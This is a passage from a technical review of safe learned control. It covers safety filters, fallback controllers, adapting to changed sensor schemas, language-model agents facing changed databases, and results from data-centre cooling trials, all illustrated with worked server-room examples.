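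Tomashevskiy, who also developed LILAC+, tests a more realistic setup in his work on forecast constraints. One neural network must infer the context from the first few transitions of each episode. A second forecasts the contexts of later episodes and a region that should contain the true context with a chosen probability. A third predicts a pessimistic value for the car's clearance, which is its distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe gap that grows with speed. The filter simulates many candidate sequences of steering and braking and keeps only those with enough predicted clearance for every context in the region. If none qualifies, the car brakes and stays in its lane.

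The table gives results on the merging task when the context has a 30% chance of changing between episodes. They are averages over two learning algorithms with three seeds each.

| Safety layer | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint based on current context | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
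| Forecast without a calibrated region | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Much of the gain over a fixed constraint comes from knowing the current context. Forecasting alone adds little, but allowing for errors in the forecast adds a large final improvement. The full method also let cars pass closer together than any other version did, so fewer collisions don't imply wider gaps.

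Tomashevskiy proves that the clearance stays above the chosen margin for the next n steps with probability at least

1 − p − n·q,

where p is the chance that the true context lies outside the forecast region and q is the chance that the clearance falls below its pessimistic prediction at any one step. With n = 10, p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, this gives 85%. For a longer run the proof adds up the risks of successive blocks. For 1,000 steps, the bound on the probability of a violation comes to 15, which says nothing, since a probability can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 1% would require a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per block.

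The guarantee assumes that p and q are correct and that the filter always finds an acceptable sequence, so it doesn't cover the emergency braking. The method estimates the size of the region from recent forecasting errors, which are a poor guide to a context unlike recent ones. Context also stays constant within an episode, so neither the proof nor the experiments cover a fault that occurs mid-drive. The results on other road layouts may be mislabeled, because the collision rates listed for a held-out "highway" layout equal the averages of the published results for merging. If the two labels are swapped, the safety layer cut collisions on the new highway from 14.76% to 1.88%, not from 11.76% to 0.34%.

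### Holding the frequency of a power grid

Grid frequency is a good test of barrier functions because it has fixed limits and can cross them within seconds. When a power station fails, frequency falls at a rate proportional to the lost power and inversely proportional to the *inertia* of the spinning generators still connected. Wind and solar plants add little inertia, so controllers have less time to react on a grid that relies on them.

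*AdapSafe* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) simulates the British grid of 2030. A learned policy adjusts the output of renewable plants after a loss of generation, and a barrier-function filter adds a correction when the policy's choice would let the frequency drop more than 0.8 Hz. The policy uses *meta-learning*, training across many versions of the grid so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The tests vary the size of the loss and the grid's inertia, and the frequency initially falls 2.5 times as fast in the worst combination as in the mildest.

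| Method | Unsafe readings in 50 test tasks | Lowest frequency deviation | Average size of control action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical adaptive controller | 54 | −0.947 Hz | 0.71 |
| Learned policy (TD3) | 57 | −0.833 Hz | 0.05 |
| Learned policy with meta-learning | 22 | −0.844 Hz | 0.03 |
| Learned policy with barrier filter | 12 | −0.825 Hz | 0.63 |
| AdapSafe (meta-learning and barrier filter) | 0 | −0.797 Hz | 0.27 |

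The filter without meta-learning let the frequency cross the limit 12 times, so the barrier function alone did not guarantee safety in these tests. Wan and colleagues explain that the guarantee fails if the filter's model differs from the real grid. They try to correct for the difference by fitting a statistical model of the prediction errors to data from the latest episode. They also vary α with the estimated risk, because every fixed value they tried was too strict in one phase of the recovery or too loose in another.

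AdapSafe did better, but it came within 0.003 Hz of the limit. Zero failures in 50 independent tests would also be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. The test grids came from the same range as the training grids, and their properties stayed fixed during each 100-second episode. The experiment supports using a barrier filter with an adaptive policy across a known range of grids, but it does not test the harder case of inertia changing halfway through an emergency.

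### When no action passes the check

Every available action may break a filter's rule. At 27 °C with k = 0.8, the room's barrier condition requires u = 1.25, which the unit can't deliver. Uncertainty can have the same effect even when a safe action exists. Suppose that at 26 °C the chiller could be either weakened or healthy with the reversed valve described earlier, and the filter has to allow for both possibilities. The weakened chiller requires u ≥ 0.67 and the reversed valve requires u ≤ 0.6, so no setting satisfies both, although a safe setting exists for each fault alone.

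Wan and colleagues deal with this through a *slack variable*, an amount by which the filter may miss its condition. The filter minimises the squared correction plus the squared slack. It then always has an answer, but with equal weights it misses the condition even when it could meet it. For the healthy room at 26 °C with a proposal of u = 0.2, this rule gives u = 0.36 instead of 0.4, and the room warms by 0.28 °C. At 27 °C with k = 0.8 and a proposal of 0.5, it gives u = 0.79 when it should use full power. Giving the slack a weight of 100 brings the first answer to within 0.001 of the safe value. The published formula for AdapSafe leaves the slack out of the constraint, so it is unclear how the software balances slack against correction.

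*FAITH* (2026) builds this priority into a neural network. The network learns to output an action that satisfies a learned safety condition and stays close to the proposed action. The penalty for missing the condition grows during training until it dominates. If no action meets the condition, the network still returns one. Using a network avoids a slow calculation at every step in systems with many motors, but the method's safety is limited by the errors of the networks involved.

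Even the least bad action may not keep the system within limits. At k = 0.8, the last resort is to cut the heat load, which the policy can't do itself. In the driving experiments, the last resort is emergency braking. A server room has no safe resting state like that of a parked car, because switching off the whole cooling system is one of the worst things a controller can do.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

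A *fallback controller* is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the learned policy is no longer reliable. For the room, a thermostat would be enough. It switches to full cooling at 24 °C and above, switches off at 21 °C and below, and otherwise leaves the setting as it is. Once the room is in this range, the thermostat keeps it between 20 and 25 °C for any k from just above 1.0 to 2.0, without estimating k. However, the compressor keeps starting and stopping, and the room is colder than the operator would like.

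The handover has to come while the fallback can still succeed. If the compressor needs three minutes to respond and the room is warming by 0.4 °C a minute, the last safe moment is at 25.8 °C. If the main unit may stop completely and a backup takes three minutes to start, it is at 24 °C. The threshold is

limit − (worst warming per minute) × (minutes until the fallback takes effect).

A rule of this kind works without identifying what went wrong. An alarm from a change detector can trigger an earlier handover, as can a filter that keeps correcting the policy or finds no acceptable action. These signals are useful additions, but a controller that relies on them alone may miss its deadline.

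Returning control to the policy should require more than a normal temperature. Suppose the chiller has weakened to k = 1.2 and responds immediately. With a policy gain of 0.1, control switches to the fallback when the room rises above 26 °C, then returns to the policy once the fallback has cooled the room to 24 °C. This cycle repeats about every 19 minutes. The simple rule keeps the room in the band, but each cycle relies on the handover working. It would be better to keep the fallback in control until the prediction errors return to normal or someone has repaired the chiller or retrained the policy.

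Control can also pass gradually. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, combine a predictive controller with a learned policy through

action = β(s)·(safe action) + (1 − β(s))·(learned action).

The weight β starts close to 1 in every state, so the predictive controller largely determines the action at first. As experience accumulates in a state, the algorithm lowers β there if it estimates that the learned action will earn more reward. The method never failed in the first 100 training episodes on four simulated tasks: two versions of blood-glucose control, a chemical reactor and a pole on a cart. An ordinary learning algorithm failed in 19 to 99 of the 100 episodes on average. The predictive controller alone never failed either, but it earned less reward than the combination eventually did.

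Tian and colleagues also measured how wrong the predictive controller's model could be before failures occurred. In the glucose task, failures occurred only when two parameters of the simulated patient were both at or below three-eighths of the values in the model. The predictive controller caused all of these failures because its model was misleading.

This scheme was designed for safe startup and could work against an operator after a fault, because the weight β depends on the state, not on the regime. A server room is near 26 °C much of the time, so β at that temperature would be close to 0 by the time the chiller weakened. The learned policy would therefore keep control where it had performed well before the fault, even though its actions there were now wrong. Averaging two actions can also be unsafe. At 27 °C with k = 1.2, an equal mix of the safe u = 0.83 and a learned u = 0.5 gives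 0.67, and the room warms by 0.2 °C.

Filters and fallbacks also need a reliable reading. After the switch to Fahrenheit, a room at 24 °C gives h = 27 − 75.2 = −48.2, so the filter itself applies full cooling. The function for the lower limit gives 57.2, which permits the cooling. The separately routed thermometer suggested earlier would prevent this if the filter and the fallback used it.

### Learning from corrected actions

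A filter changes the data a policy learns from. Suppose the policy proposes u = 0.2 at 26 °C, the filter applies 0.4, and the room warms by a harmless 0.2 °C. If the algorithm records 0.2 as the action, the policy learns that 0.2 is a good choice. If it records 0.4, the data are correct, but the policy never learns that its own proposal was unsafe. Wan and colleagues warn that storing only corrected actions fills the memory with safe, high-reward experience and makes the policy depend on the filter. Oh and colleagues describe *chattering*, in which a policy that doesn't account for its filter keeps attempting unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides make the system oscillate.

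The usual remedy is to store the policy's proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward when the filter corrects it. AdapSafe's penalty is five times the size of the correction, so changing an action from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the reward by 1. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists other versions, including a constant penalty for any correction. It also cites evidence that training with a filter can need less data, because the policy explores only safe states.

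The policy and the dynamics model need different training data, so *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy on the proposed action and the model on the executed action. In the room example, the temperature rose by 0.2 °C. Estimating k from the proposed u = 0.2 instead of the executed action gives k = (1.0 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4.0, twice the true value. A filter using this estimate would accept u = 0.2 next time, and the room would warm by 0.6 °C.

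Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a perfect filter can reach the same long-run performance as the best safe policy, as long as it keeps the same filter when deployed. Their proof assumes that the dynamics and the filter never change.

When the dynamics change, a filter with the wrong model can give the policy the wrong training signal. In the weakened room, the filter that still assumes k = 2.0 accepts u = 0.4 at 26 °C, so the policy receives no penalty for an unsafe action. The cautious filter has the opposite fault in a healthy room. Each time the policy chooses u = 0.5 to hold 26 °C, the filter raises the setting to 0.67, and AdapSafe's penalty would deduct 0.83 points for a safe action.

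## How can a policy keep working when its observation schema changes?

The filter and the fallback controller protect the server room only if they receive a correct temperature. If a gateway update changes the feed, the safest response is to reject the new readings before any controller acts on them. An engineer or a program can then work out how to translate them. Some policies can tolerate certain changes without translation.

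### Checking the feed before the policy uses it

A written schema records what the policy expects from each field. For the server room it could look like this:

| Field | Unit | Allowed range | Largest change in one minute | Oldest usable reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inlet_temp | °C | 10 to 40 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| humidity | % | 5 to 95 | 10 | 5 minutes |

The file also carries a version number, which changes whenever someone edits a field. To catch misordered features, Bista recommends a *schema hash*, a short code calculated from the schema. The training program stores the hash with the policy, and the controller does not start if the feed's hash differs. Bista also recommends unit tests, which might send one known record through the code and check that 24 °C arrives in the position where the policy reads temperature.

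A hash covers only what the supplier declares. If the gateway starts sending Fahrenheit but still labels the field °C, the hash stays the same. The range check catches this fault because 75.2 is above 40. It would miss a swap of temperature and humidity when humidity is 30%, since 30 °C is a plausible temperature. The limit on change catches the swap because the room cannot warm from 24 to 30 °C in a minute. After a restart there is no previous reading to compare with, so the swap could pass every check in the table.

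Some faults leave the value plausible but make it old or meaningless. Bista therefore proposes that the policy receive

o = [ z, Δ, m ],

where z holds the measured values, Δ their ages and m a marker of whether each value is valid. A temperature of 24 °C from eight minutes ago becomes (24, 8, 1), and a missing one becomes (0, 0, 0). The marker distinguishes a missing reading from a true 0 °C.

A controller can use the age to estimate the current temperature. Suppose that the last reading was 24 °C, eight minutes ago, and that u has been 0.7 since then. In a healthy room the temperature is now

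24 + 8·(1.0 − 2.0·0.7) = 20.8 °C.

If the chiller weakened to k = 1.2 just after that reading, the room is at 25.3 °C. Knowing a reading's age therefore helps with a delay but not with a fault that the delay hides. A learned policy also needs to encounter old and missing readings during training, or it won't learn to use the extra inputs.

Bista adds a drift detector that compares each field's training values with its recent values. It sorts both sets into 30 bins and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The example code flags a field when the divergence exceeds 0.10. Switching a temperature field to Fahrenheit would produce a divergence far above that threshold.

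The threshold is too sensitive for short records. A temperature bin that held 1% of the training data but no recent readings adds about 0.15, enough to raise an alarm on its own. An hour of normal operation contains only 60 readings and can easily leave such a bin empty. The detector is better suited to long logs. For short ones, it needs wider bins and a threshold set from healthy data.

For planned changes, Bista recommends *shadow mode*, in which the new system calculates actions but does not carry them out. An operator could apply this to a gateway update by sending the old and new feeds to two copies of the policy for a day. If one copy outputs u = 0.5 and the other outputs 1, the operator finds the fault before it affects the room.

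### Translating new readings into old ones

An *adapter* converts new observations into the format the policy was trained on, so the policy does not have to change. If someone knows that the new readings are in Fahrenheit, the adapter is the standard conversion. Otherwise, a model of the room can supply the missing information.

Suppose the room is at 24 °C when the readings change format. The controller ignores them for five minutes and follows a planned sequence of cooling settings. The room equation gives the expected temperature after each minute.

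| Minute | u in the previous minute | Expected temperature (°C) | Reading from a healthy room | Reading if k has fallen to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 24.0 | 75.20 | 75.20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 76.28 | 76.57 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 25.2 | 77.36 | 77.94 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 24.6 | 76.28 | 78.01 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 24.0 | 75.20 | 78.08 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 23.4 | 74.12 | 78.15 |

*Least squares* finds the straight line that minimises the squared differences between its output and the expected temperatures. If x is the reading and T the expected temperature, the slope is

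Σ (x − mean x)·(T − mean T) / Σ (x − mean x)².

For the healthy room this is 3.564/6.415 = 0.556. The line must also pass through the two means, 75.74 and 24.3, so the adapter is

T = 0.556·reading − 17.8,

which is the conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

This works only if the room's temperature changes. If it stays at 24 °C, every reading is 75.2 and many different lines fit. The six readings in the table cover only 1.8 °C, so sensor noise of 0.2 °C gives the slope a typical error of about 14%. The adapter would still be accurate near 24 °C, but at 27 °C it would typically be wrong by about 0.4 °C. Choosing from a list of likely units avoids most of this error. A room at 24 °C gives 75.2 in Fahrenheit and about 297 in kelvins, so one reading is enough to tell them apart.

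The method can fail if the dynamics change at the same time as the readings. Suppose k falls to 1.2 and the controller holds u at 0.5 while it collects data. The model predicts 24 °C every minute, but the room warms by 0.4 °C a minute and the reading rises by 0.72. Least squares then gives an adapter with a slope of zero that converts every reading to 24 °C, which matches the model's predictions exactly. The policy keeps u at 0.5, and the room leaves the band in the eighth minute.

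The planned sequence in the table would have exposed this fault. With the weakened chiller, the expected temperature falls from 25.2 to 23.4 °C between minutes 2 and 5 while the reading rises slightly, so no straight line fits well. An adapter should therefore go into use only if it fits data from several cooling settings.

Varying the settings cannot always distinguish a change in dynamics from a change in observation format, because a proportional rise in heat load and cooling strength looks like a change of units. If the operator doubles both when the format changes, least squares produces an adapter that halves every difference from 24 °C, so a room at 28 °C appears to be at 26 °C. Fitting the adapter to readings from a separately routed thermometer avoids this problem.

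### Two sensors that look the same

An adapter may also have to work out which sensor produced each unnamed column. Suppose a new feed contains unlabelled temperature columns from two identical server rooms, A and B. Both rooms average 24 °C, vary by the same amount and respond to similar disturbances. Any record of readings is then equally probable under either labelling, so an observer who starts out 50% confident in each will still be 50% confident after a year of data.

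Swapping the labels matters even though the columns look alike, because each cooling unit then responds to the other room's temperature. The cooler room gets more cooling and the warmer one gets less, so with a gain of 0.1, any difference between the rooms grows by 20% a minute. If one room starts 0.1 °C above 24 °C and the other 0.1 °C below, the warmer room passes 27 °C in the 19th minute.

The controller can identify which column belongs to which room by changing one unit's setting, but not from the readings alone. For example, it holds both units at u = 0.5, then raises A's setting to 0.6 for five minutes, which cools room A by 1 °C and leaves room B unchanged. With sensor noise of 0.2 °C, choosing the column that fell further as room A's is correct about 99% of the time. A log that includes both units' past settings can also help if those settings differed enough.

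Two thermometers in the same place don't need this test. A policy should treat them the same way, so it can swap them without harm.

### Policies that accept missing or reordered inputs

*Sensor dropout* switches off random inputs during training so that the policy learns not to depend on any single one. The policy also needs information about which inputs are missing. Suppose it averages the readings from three thermometers, all at 24 °C, and one fails. If the code replaces the missing value with 0, the average falls to 16 °C and the policy turns off the cooling. Averaging only the valid readings keeps the result at 24 °C.

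Random dropout rarely exposes a policy to severe failures during training. If each of three sensors is off 10% of the time, exactly one works in only 2.7% of training steps. With about a hundred sensors, losing half of them at once is so rare that training may never include it. This helps explain why the fusion policy described earlier performed poorly when far more than the usual tenth of its sensors were off. A designer who expects large outages can first draw the number of working sensors and then choose which ones to switch off, so that training often includes steps with few working sensors.

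Reordered inputs need a different design. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), Tang and Ha pass every input through a copy of the same small network. Each copy receives one input and the previous action, and keeps a memory of what it has received. An attention mechanism then combines their outputs in a weighted sum of the form

Σ w_i · v_i,

where v_i is the information from input i and w_i is its weight. The order of the terms does not affect a sum, so the combined signal does not depend on the order of the inputs. Such a network is *permutation-invariant*.

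Each copy has to infer what its input measures from how that input changes. In the server room, raising u from 0.5 to 0.7 should lower a temperature by 0.4 °C in the next minute but may hardly change humidity. A reading taken before any movement gives less information, so the policy may need a few steps to adjust after a reordering. Tang and Ha's agents, tested on simulated control tasks and video games, could continue after repeated reorderings within an episode. The tests measured task scores, not time outside a safe operating band.

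A permutation-invariant policy trained on Celsius values can still respond wrongly to Fahrenheit ones. It also can't distinguish two inputs that have the same history and the same response to past actions, even if the right action depends on which is which.

Adding a description to each input removes some of this ambiguity. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* trains a policy on many sensor layouts and includes the sensor positions in its input, so an operator can move the sensors without retraining it. The researchers compared this policy with others trained on a single layout, testing each new layout from 20 starting conditions. Of the single-layout policies, an ordinary fully connected network performed worst under small shifts, although the researchers matched each shifted sensor to the nearest of 64 fixed positions for this network.

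Policies that control several kinds of robot can use the same idea. The policy receives each joint's angle and speed along with a description of the joint, such as its place on the body and its range of motion. One shared network processes all the joints, so adding legs only makes the input list longer. But the descriptions must be correct. If a technician moves a thermometer and doesn't update its recorded position, the policy gets a normal reading with the wrong description.

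### Learning a new input layer

A larger change may leave no simple match between old and new fields, for example when a camera replaces a thermometer. *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization* (Sun et al., 2022) describes a method that keeps the agent's learned dynamics model and trains a new *encoder*, the part of the network that turns observations into an internal state. Training penalises the new encoder when the old model, using the encoder's states, mispredicts the next state or the reward.

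In the server room, let the internal state be z = c·reading + d. The old model predicts that z changes by 1.0 − 2.0·u each minute. A Fahrenheit reading changes by 1.8 times as much, so c must be 1/1.8, or 0.556. The transitions don't determine d, because adding 5 °C to every state wouldn't affect the changes. If the reward is highest at 24 °C, matching the reward predictions gives d = −17.8. This example therefore needs both parts of the penalty. Both assume that the old model is still correct, so a chiller fault can cause errors in the encoder, as it can in the adapter.

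*Reward as Observation* (2026) transfers a policy without matching the old observations to the new ones. It covers cases in which the observations change completely but the states, actions, dynamics and reward function stay the same. A policy first learns to act in the old environment from reward signals instead of ordinary observations. Because the reward function is unchanged, this policy also works in the new environment, where it teaches a second policy that uses the new observations. The second policy learns by DAgger, a method in which the teacher labels each situation the learner encounters with the action the teacher would take.

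A reward is one number, so it usually leaves out much of the state. Suppose the reward in the server room is minus the distance from 24 °C. A reward of −2 could then mean 22 °C or 26 °C. If the controller sets u to 0.7 for a minute, the reward becomes −2.4 if the room started at 22 °C and −1.6 if it started at 26 °C. The policy can therefore work out which side of 24 °C the room is on, but only by acting first, and at 18.2 °C the same action would take the room out of the band.

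The new policy learned much faster with this teacher than from scratch. The demonstrations include a move from two-dimensional to three-dimensional observations, and a simulated mobile robot operating in realistic reconstructions of building interiors without prior training there. These results concern transfer and learning speed, so they don't show how far a controlled quantity would stray during the transition.

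The method also needs a reward signal unaffected by the schema change. If the reward and the temperature reading come from the same gateway, the Fahrenheit switch corrupts both. If the reward comes from a separate thermometer, the operator could use that thermometer to fit an adapter directly. The method is more useful for camera images, where no short formula connects the new observations to the old ones.

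### Language-model agents and changed databases

A typical control policy receives only numbers, but a language model can also read field names and documentation. If "temp_in" becomes "inlet_temp_f", the model can infer both the new name and the unit. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested a related skill on a database of Amazon product reviews with abbreviated, uninformative column names. An agent answers 40 questions and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer earns

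1 − (queries used) / 15,

and a wrong one earns nothing. After question 20, the database changes in four ways:

- Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old price column remains.
- Office products get a new column for verified purchases, with values in only 70% of rows.
- The dates of instrument reviews now also appear in separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original values are missing.
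- The instruments' attribute table gets a "_legacy" suffix and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it.

An old query raises an error only if it uses the attribute table's former name. A query on the old price column still runs but returns outdated prices, and a query on the original dates omits reviews without raising an error. The price and date changes resemble the sensor faults that pass through a controller without an error.

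Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on every question. The table shows total scores out of 40 for seven of the twelve systems. The fresh-start scores are calculated from the published gains.

| Memory system and model | With experience | Fresh start each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (a coding agent), Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Mem0 (retrieves ten relevant memories), GPT-5.4 | 17.2 | 4.3 |
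| Full conversation history, Opus 4.7 | 15.7 | 6.1 |
| Full conversation history, Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| Full conversation history, GPT-5.4 | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| Written notes, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 7.3 |
| ACE (updates a playbook), GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

Experience helped every system over the full 40 questions. But the totals combine questions from before and after the migration, so they don't show how much the schema change reduced performance or how quickly agents recovered. Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly held on to early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Newer models may score better than those tested.

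*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies written procedures that agents reuse, such as instructions for deploying software. These can become outdated when a service or data format changes. The paper's monitor, SkillGuard, identifies which details a procedure relies on, then checks whether they still hold. For example, it ignores a changed version number in a comment but reports one in a required dependency. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where the procedure was still valid.

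SkillGuard did less well with schema changes, detecting three of five and repairing two. Rewriting the procedure with a full description of the change repaired four. With only five cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Fan and colleagues explain that schema details often appear in ordinary prose or example outputs, and that several fields may have to change together.

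SkillGuard repaired 25 of the 32 changes it detected (78%), but the test contained 42 changes, so it repaired only 60% of the total. The same principle could still reduce false alarms in a control system. If a gateway adds a field that the policy doesn't use, the change needs no response as long as the code selects fields by name.

Some developers now inject schema changes into the environments they use to train language-model agents.

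### Checking remembered facts by acting

Reading the new schema doesn't help an agent that still relies on outdated memory. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) compares each action's result with the results stored in memory. If the results repeatedly disagree, the system retries the action several times and replaces the old records.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Yin and Du changed semantic mappings so that remembered steps no longer produced the expected results. An agent with ordinary memory succeeded in 85% of 20 rounds before the change and in none after it. With GLOVE, it succeeded in 85% of rounds after one change and 95% after another.

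An agent that only replaces old memories with the latest result can keep avoiding an action after it becomes safe. In a grid world, one agent remembered that moving down led into a hole. A later change made that move safe, but the agent never chose it in 381 actions, so it never got a new result to replace the old memory. A controller that permanently ignored a faulty temperature field could likewise fail to detect that the field had been repaired.

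Checking by repeating actions is harder in a physical system. One repeat is enough if the result is always the same, but when results are random, the bound that Yin and Du use requires about 220 repeats to estimate the probabilities of two possible results to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A controller must also return the room to exactly the same temperature before repeating an action. GLOVE has a slower version that waits for similar situations to arise naturally. After two changes in the grid world, it recovered at episodes 32 and 54, compared with 26 and 45 for immediate repetition.

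### From renamed fields to a control deadline

These results support using language models to interpret a changed feed, but they are weak evidence that the models can keep a machine within limits while doing so. A database query in *Continual Learning Bench* deducts a fifteenth of a point and leaves the data unchanged, whereas an exploratory action in the server room changes the temperature. GLOVE's experiments include one continuous-control task, driving a car up a hill, but they changed its dynamics rather than its observation schema. The agent with ordinary memory also succeeded in at least 90% of rounds without GLOVE, so the task left little room for improvement.

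The time available depends on what controls the room while the model works. If the policy keeps acting on Fahrenheit readings, the room reaches 18 °C in six minutes. If a range check blocks the feed and the controller holds u at 0.5, a healthy room stays at 24 °C and there is no immediate deadline. If k also falls to 1.2, the 7.5-minute limit applies again. A thermostat with its own thermometer removes that limit too, because it can keep the weakened room in the band without the main feed.

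The language model can then propose an adapter while the thermostat remains in control. The thermostat moves a healthy room between 20 and 25 °C, so an hour of paired readings should determine the adapter's slope to within a few per cent. A simple program can reject the adapter if its output doesn't match the second thermometer. The policy can run in shadow mode before it takes over again.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) uses a similar division of work. A language model receives an existing policy written as code, the environment's source code and a description of the new observation setting. It must find what the policy assumes about such things as the number of observations and the coordinate system, then rewrite the code for the new setting. It may check the syntax but may not run the simulator, train a model or look at earlier scores.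 These limits make the task a demanding test of whether the model can adapt a policy by reading alone. An operator would have no reason to forbid testing and should check the revised code before using it.

Once the revised code is in use, the language model no longer has to run at every step. This matters more on a fast machine than in a server room with one decision a minute. The four-legged robot described earlier acts 100 times a second, so a ten-second wait for the model's output spans 1,000 actions, during which another controller has to keep the robot upright.

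## What do results from real systems show?

Most of the results so far come from simulations. Engineers have also run learned controllers in working buildings and data centres, tested them on experimental hardware, and fed recordings from real systems into a simulator. A working building has real wear, maintenance and sensor faults, but engineers can't repeatedly break its chillers to test a controller. They can replay a recording as often as needed, but it doesn't show how the real system would have responded to a different action.

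### Cooling in working data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. By 2018, a successor was applying its own settings in several Google data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the successor works. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions that break safety limits or whose effects it can't predict confidently. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the learned system breaks a limit, control returns automatically to conventional rules.

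Average energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google had confined the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao call the operation safe but publish no temperature limits, fault counts or time outside the limits, so readers can't calculate a violation rate.

Researchers have questioned other parts of Google's record. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted an earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the Google system as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it wasn't predictive control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), whose team included DeepMind and Google staff, provide some support for the reinforcement-learning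 label in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the core of their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives limits of 18–30 °C and 13–80% relative humidity. In a pilot that began in 2021, a policy trained in a physics simulator cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. The policy sets only the airflow, while separate loops in the building management system control temperature and humidity, so it can't turn off the equipment that cools the air. It can still overheat servers by setting the airflow too low, because hot exhaust air then mixes back into the supply. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification as weather and server load changed, but doesn't say how many hours that covers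 or describe any equipment fault.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed trial, run in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The researchers trained a policy on the site's records and ran it for over 2,000 hours in two server rooms. The policy had to keep the cold aisles, where servers draw in air, below 25 °C. Cooling was 14–21% more efficient than with conventional controllers, and the researchers observed no violations.

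Their policy learns about the limit through its reward. For each cold-aisle sensor, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of

ln( 1 + e^(T − limit) ).

The penalty is 0.05 when the air is 3 °C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at 1 °C above it. The policy therefore starts to lose reward before it breaks the limit, but the penalty doesn't block any action.

For added protection, the operator introduced the policy gradually, letting it control four of the 11 cooling units in a room at first, then six, and finally all of them. In the longest continuous test, which lasted 14 days, the policy controlled only four units. The main comparison includes only 79 hours with every unit under its control. The 2,000 hours are therefore mostly evidence about how the policy performs when conventional controllers run the other units in the room.

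Zhan and colleagues also built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, and lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C. Their policy had no violations in six-hour tests at three levels of server load, while two other learning methods used less energy but did poorly on thermal safety. The limit was tight enough for some methods to break it, which makes the lack of violations more informative. However, the tests did not vary the condition of the cooling unit.

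Checking each action may be safer than relying on a penalty in the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe actions before they take effect. The method had far fewer thermal violations than one that put safety into the reward, and it still saved substantial power.

### Sensor faults and software changes in two buildings

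Luo and colleagues give the fullest account of problems during live operation. Their system, BCOOLER, ran the plants that chill water for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In each three-month trial, BCOOLER alternated daily with a conventional controller from Trane, a building-management company. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

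BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on measured quantities. One of the measured limits required the supply water to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). BCOOLER could guarantee that its settings stayed within their limits, but it had to predict the measurements. Ten neural networks predicted each measurement, and BCOOLER accepted an action only if the average of their predictions plus the standard deviation met the limit. For the supply water, an average prediction of 44.5 °F would pass with a standard deviation of 0.3 °F but fail with one of 0.7 °F.

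Conventional control provided much of the remaining protection. A fixed rule set the number of chillers to run, and the building management system could alter an unsafe command. The building returned to the conventional controller if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no acceptable action. The latter happened because some of the limits contradicted each other.

BCOOLER met the 24 limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some violations occurred because engineers had set limits too tightly, and the engineers relaxed these limits during the trial. A long-run comparison of violations would therefore reflect changes in the limits as well as in the controller.

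The plants changed in other ways. Dirt reduces a heat exchanger's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensor readings drifted, then jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. The team also changed the software that turns BCOOLER's decisions into equipment commands several times during the live experiments.

The data had many of the faults that can make a policy fail silently, including missing values, frozen sensors, sudden jumps and impossible readings. Some sensors used different units from their limits. For example, a Celsius reading of 10 would pass a check against an upper limit of 45 °F, although 10 °C is 50 °F. The team found several of these faults before the trials by examining the records. Automatic checks caught many later ones, but the team found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after the building had switched back to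 the conventional controller.

BCOOLER also learned to compensate for faulty sensors, which saved energy but created a new risk. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the supply water sensor, so BCOOLER could set the chiller to 47 °F and still get water at 45 °F. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit. BCOOLER retrained daily on all its data, most of which would still come from the old calibration. New readings might lead it to correct the setting sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

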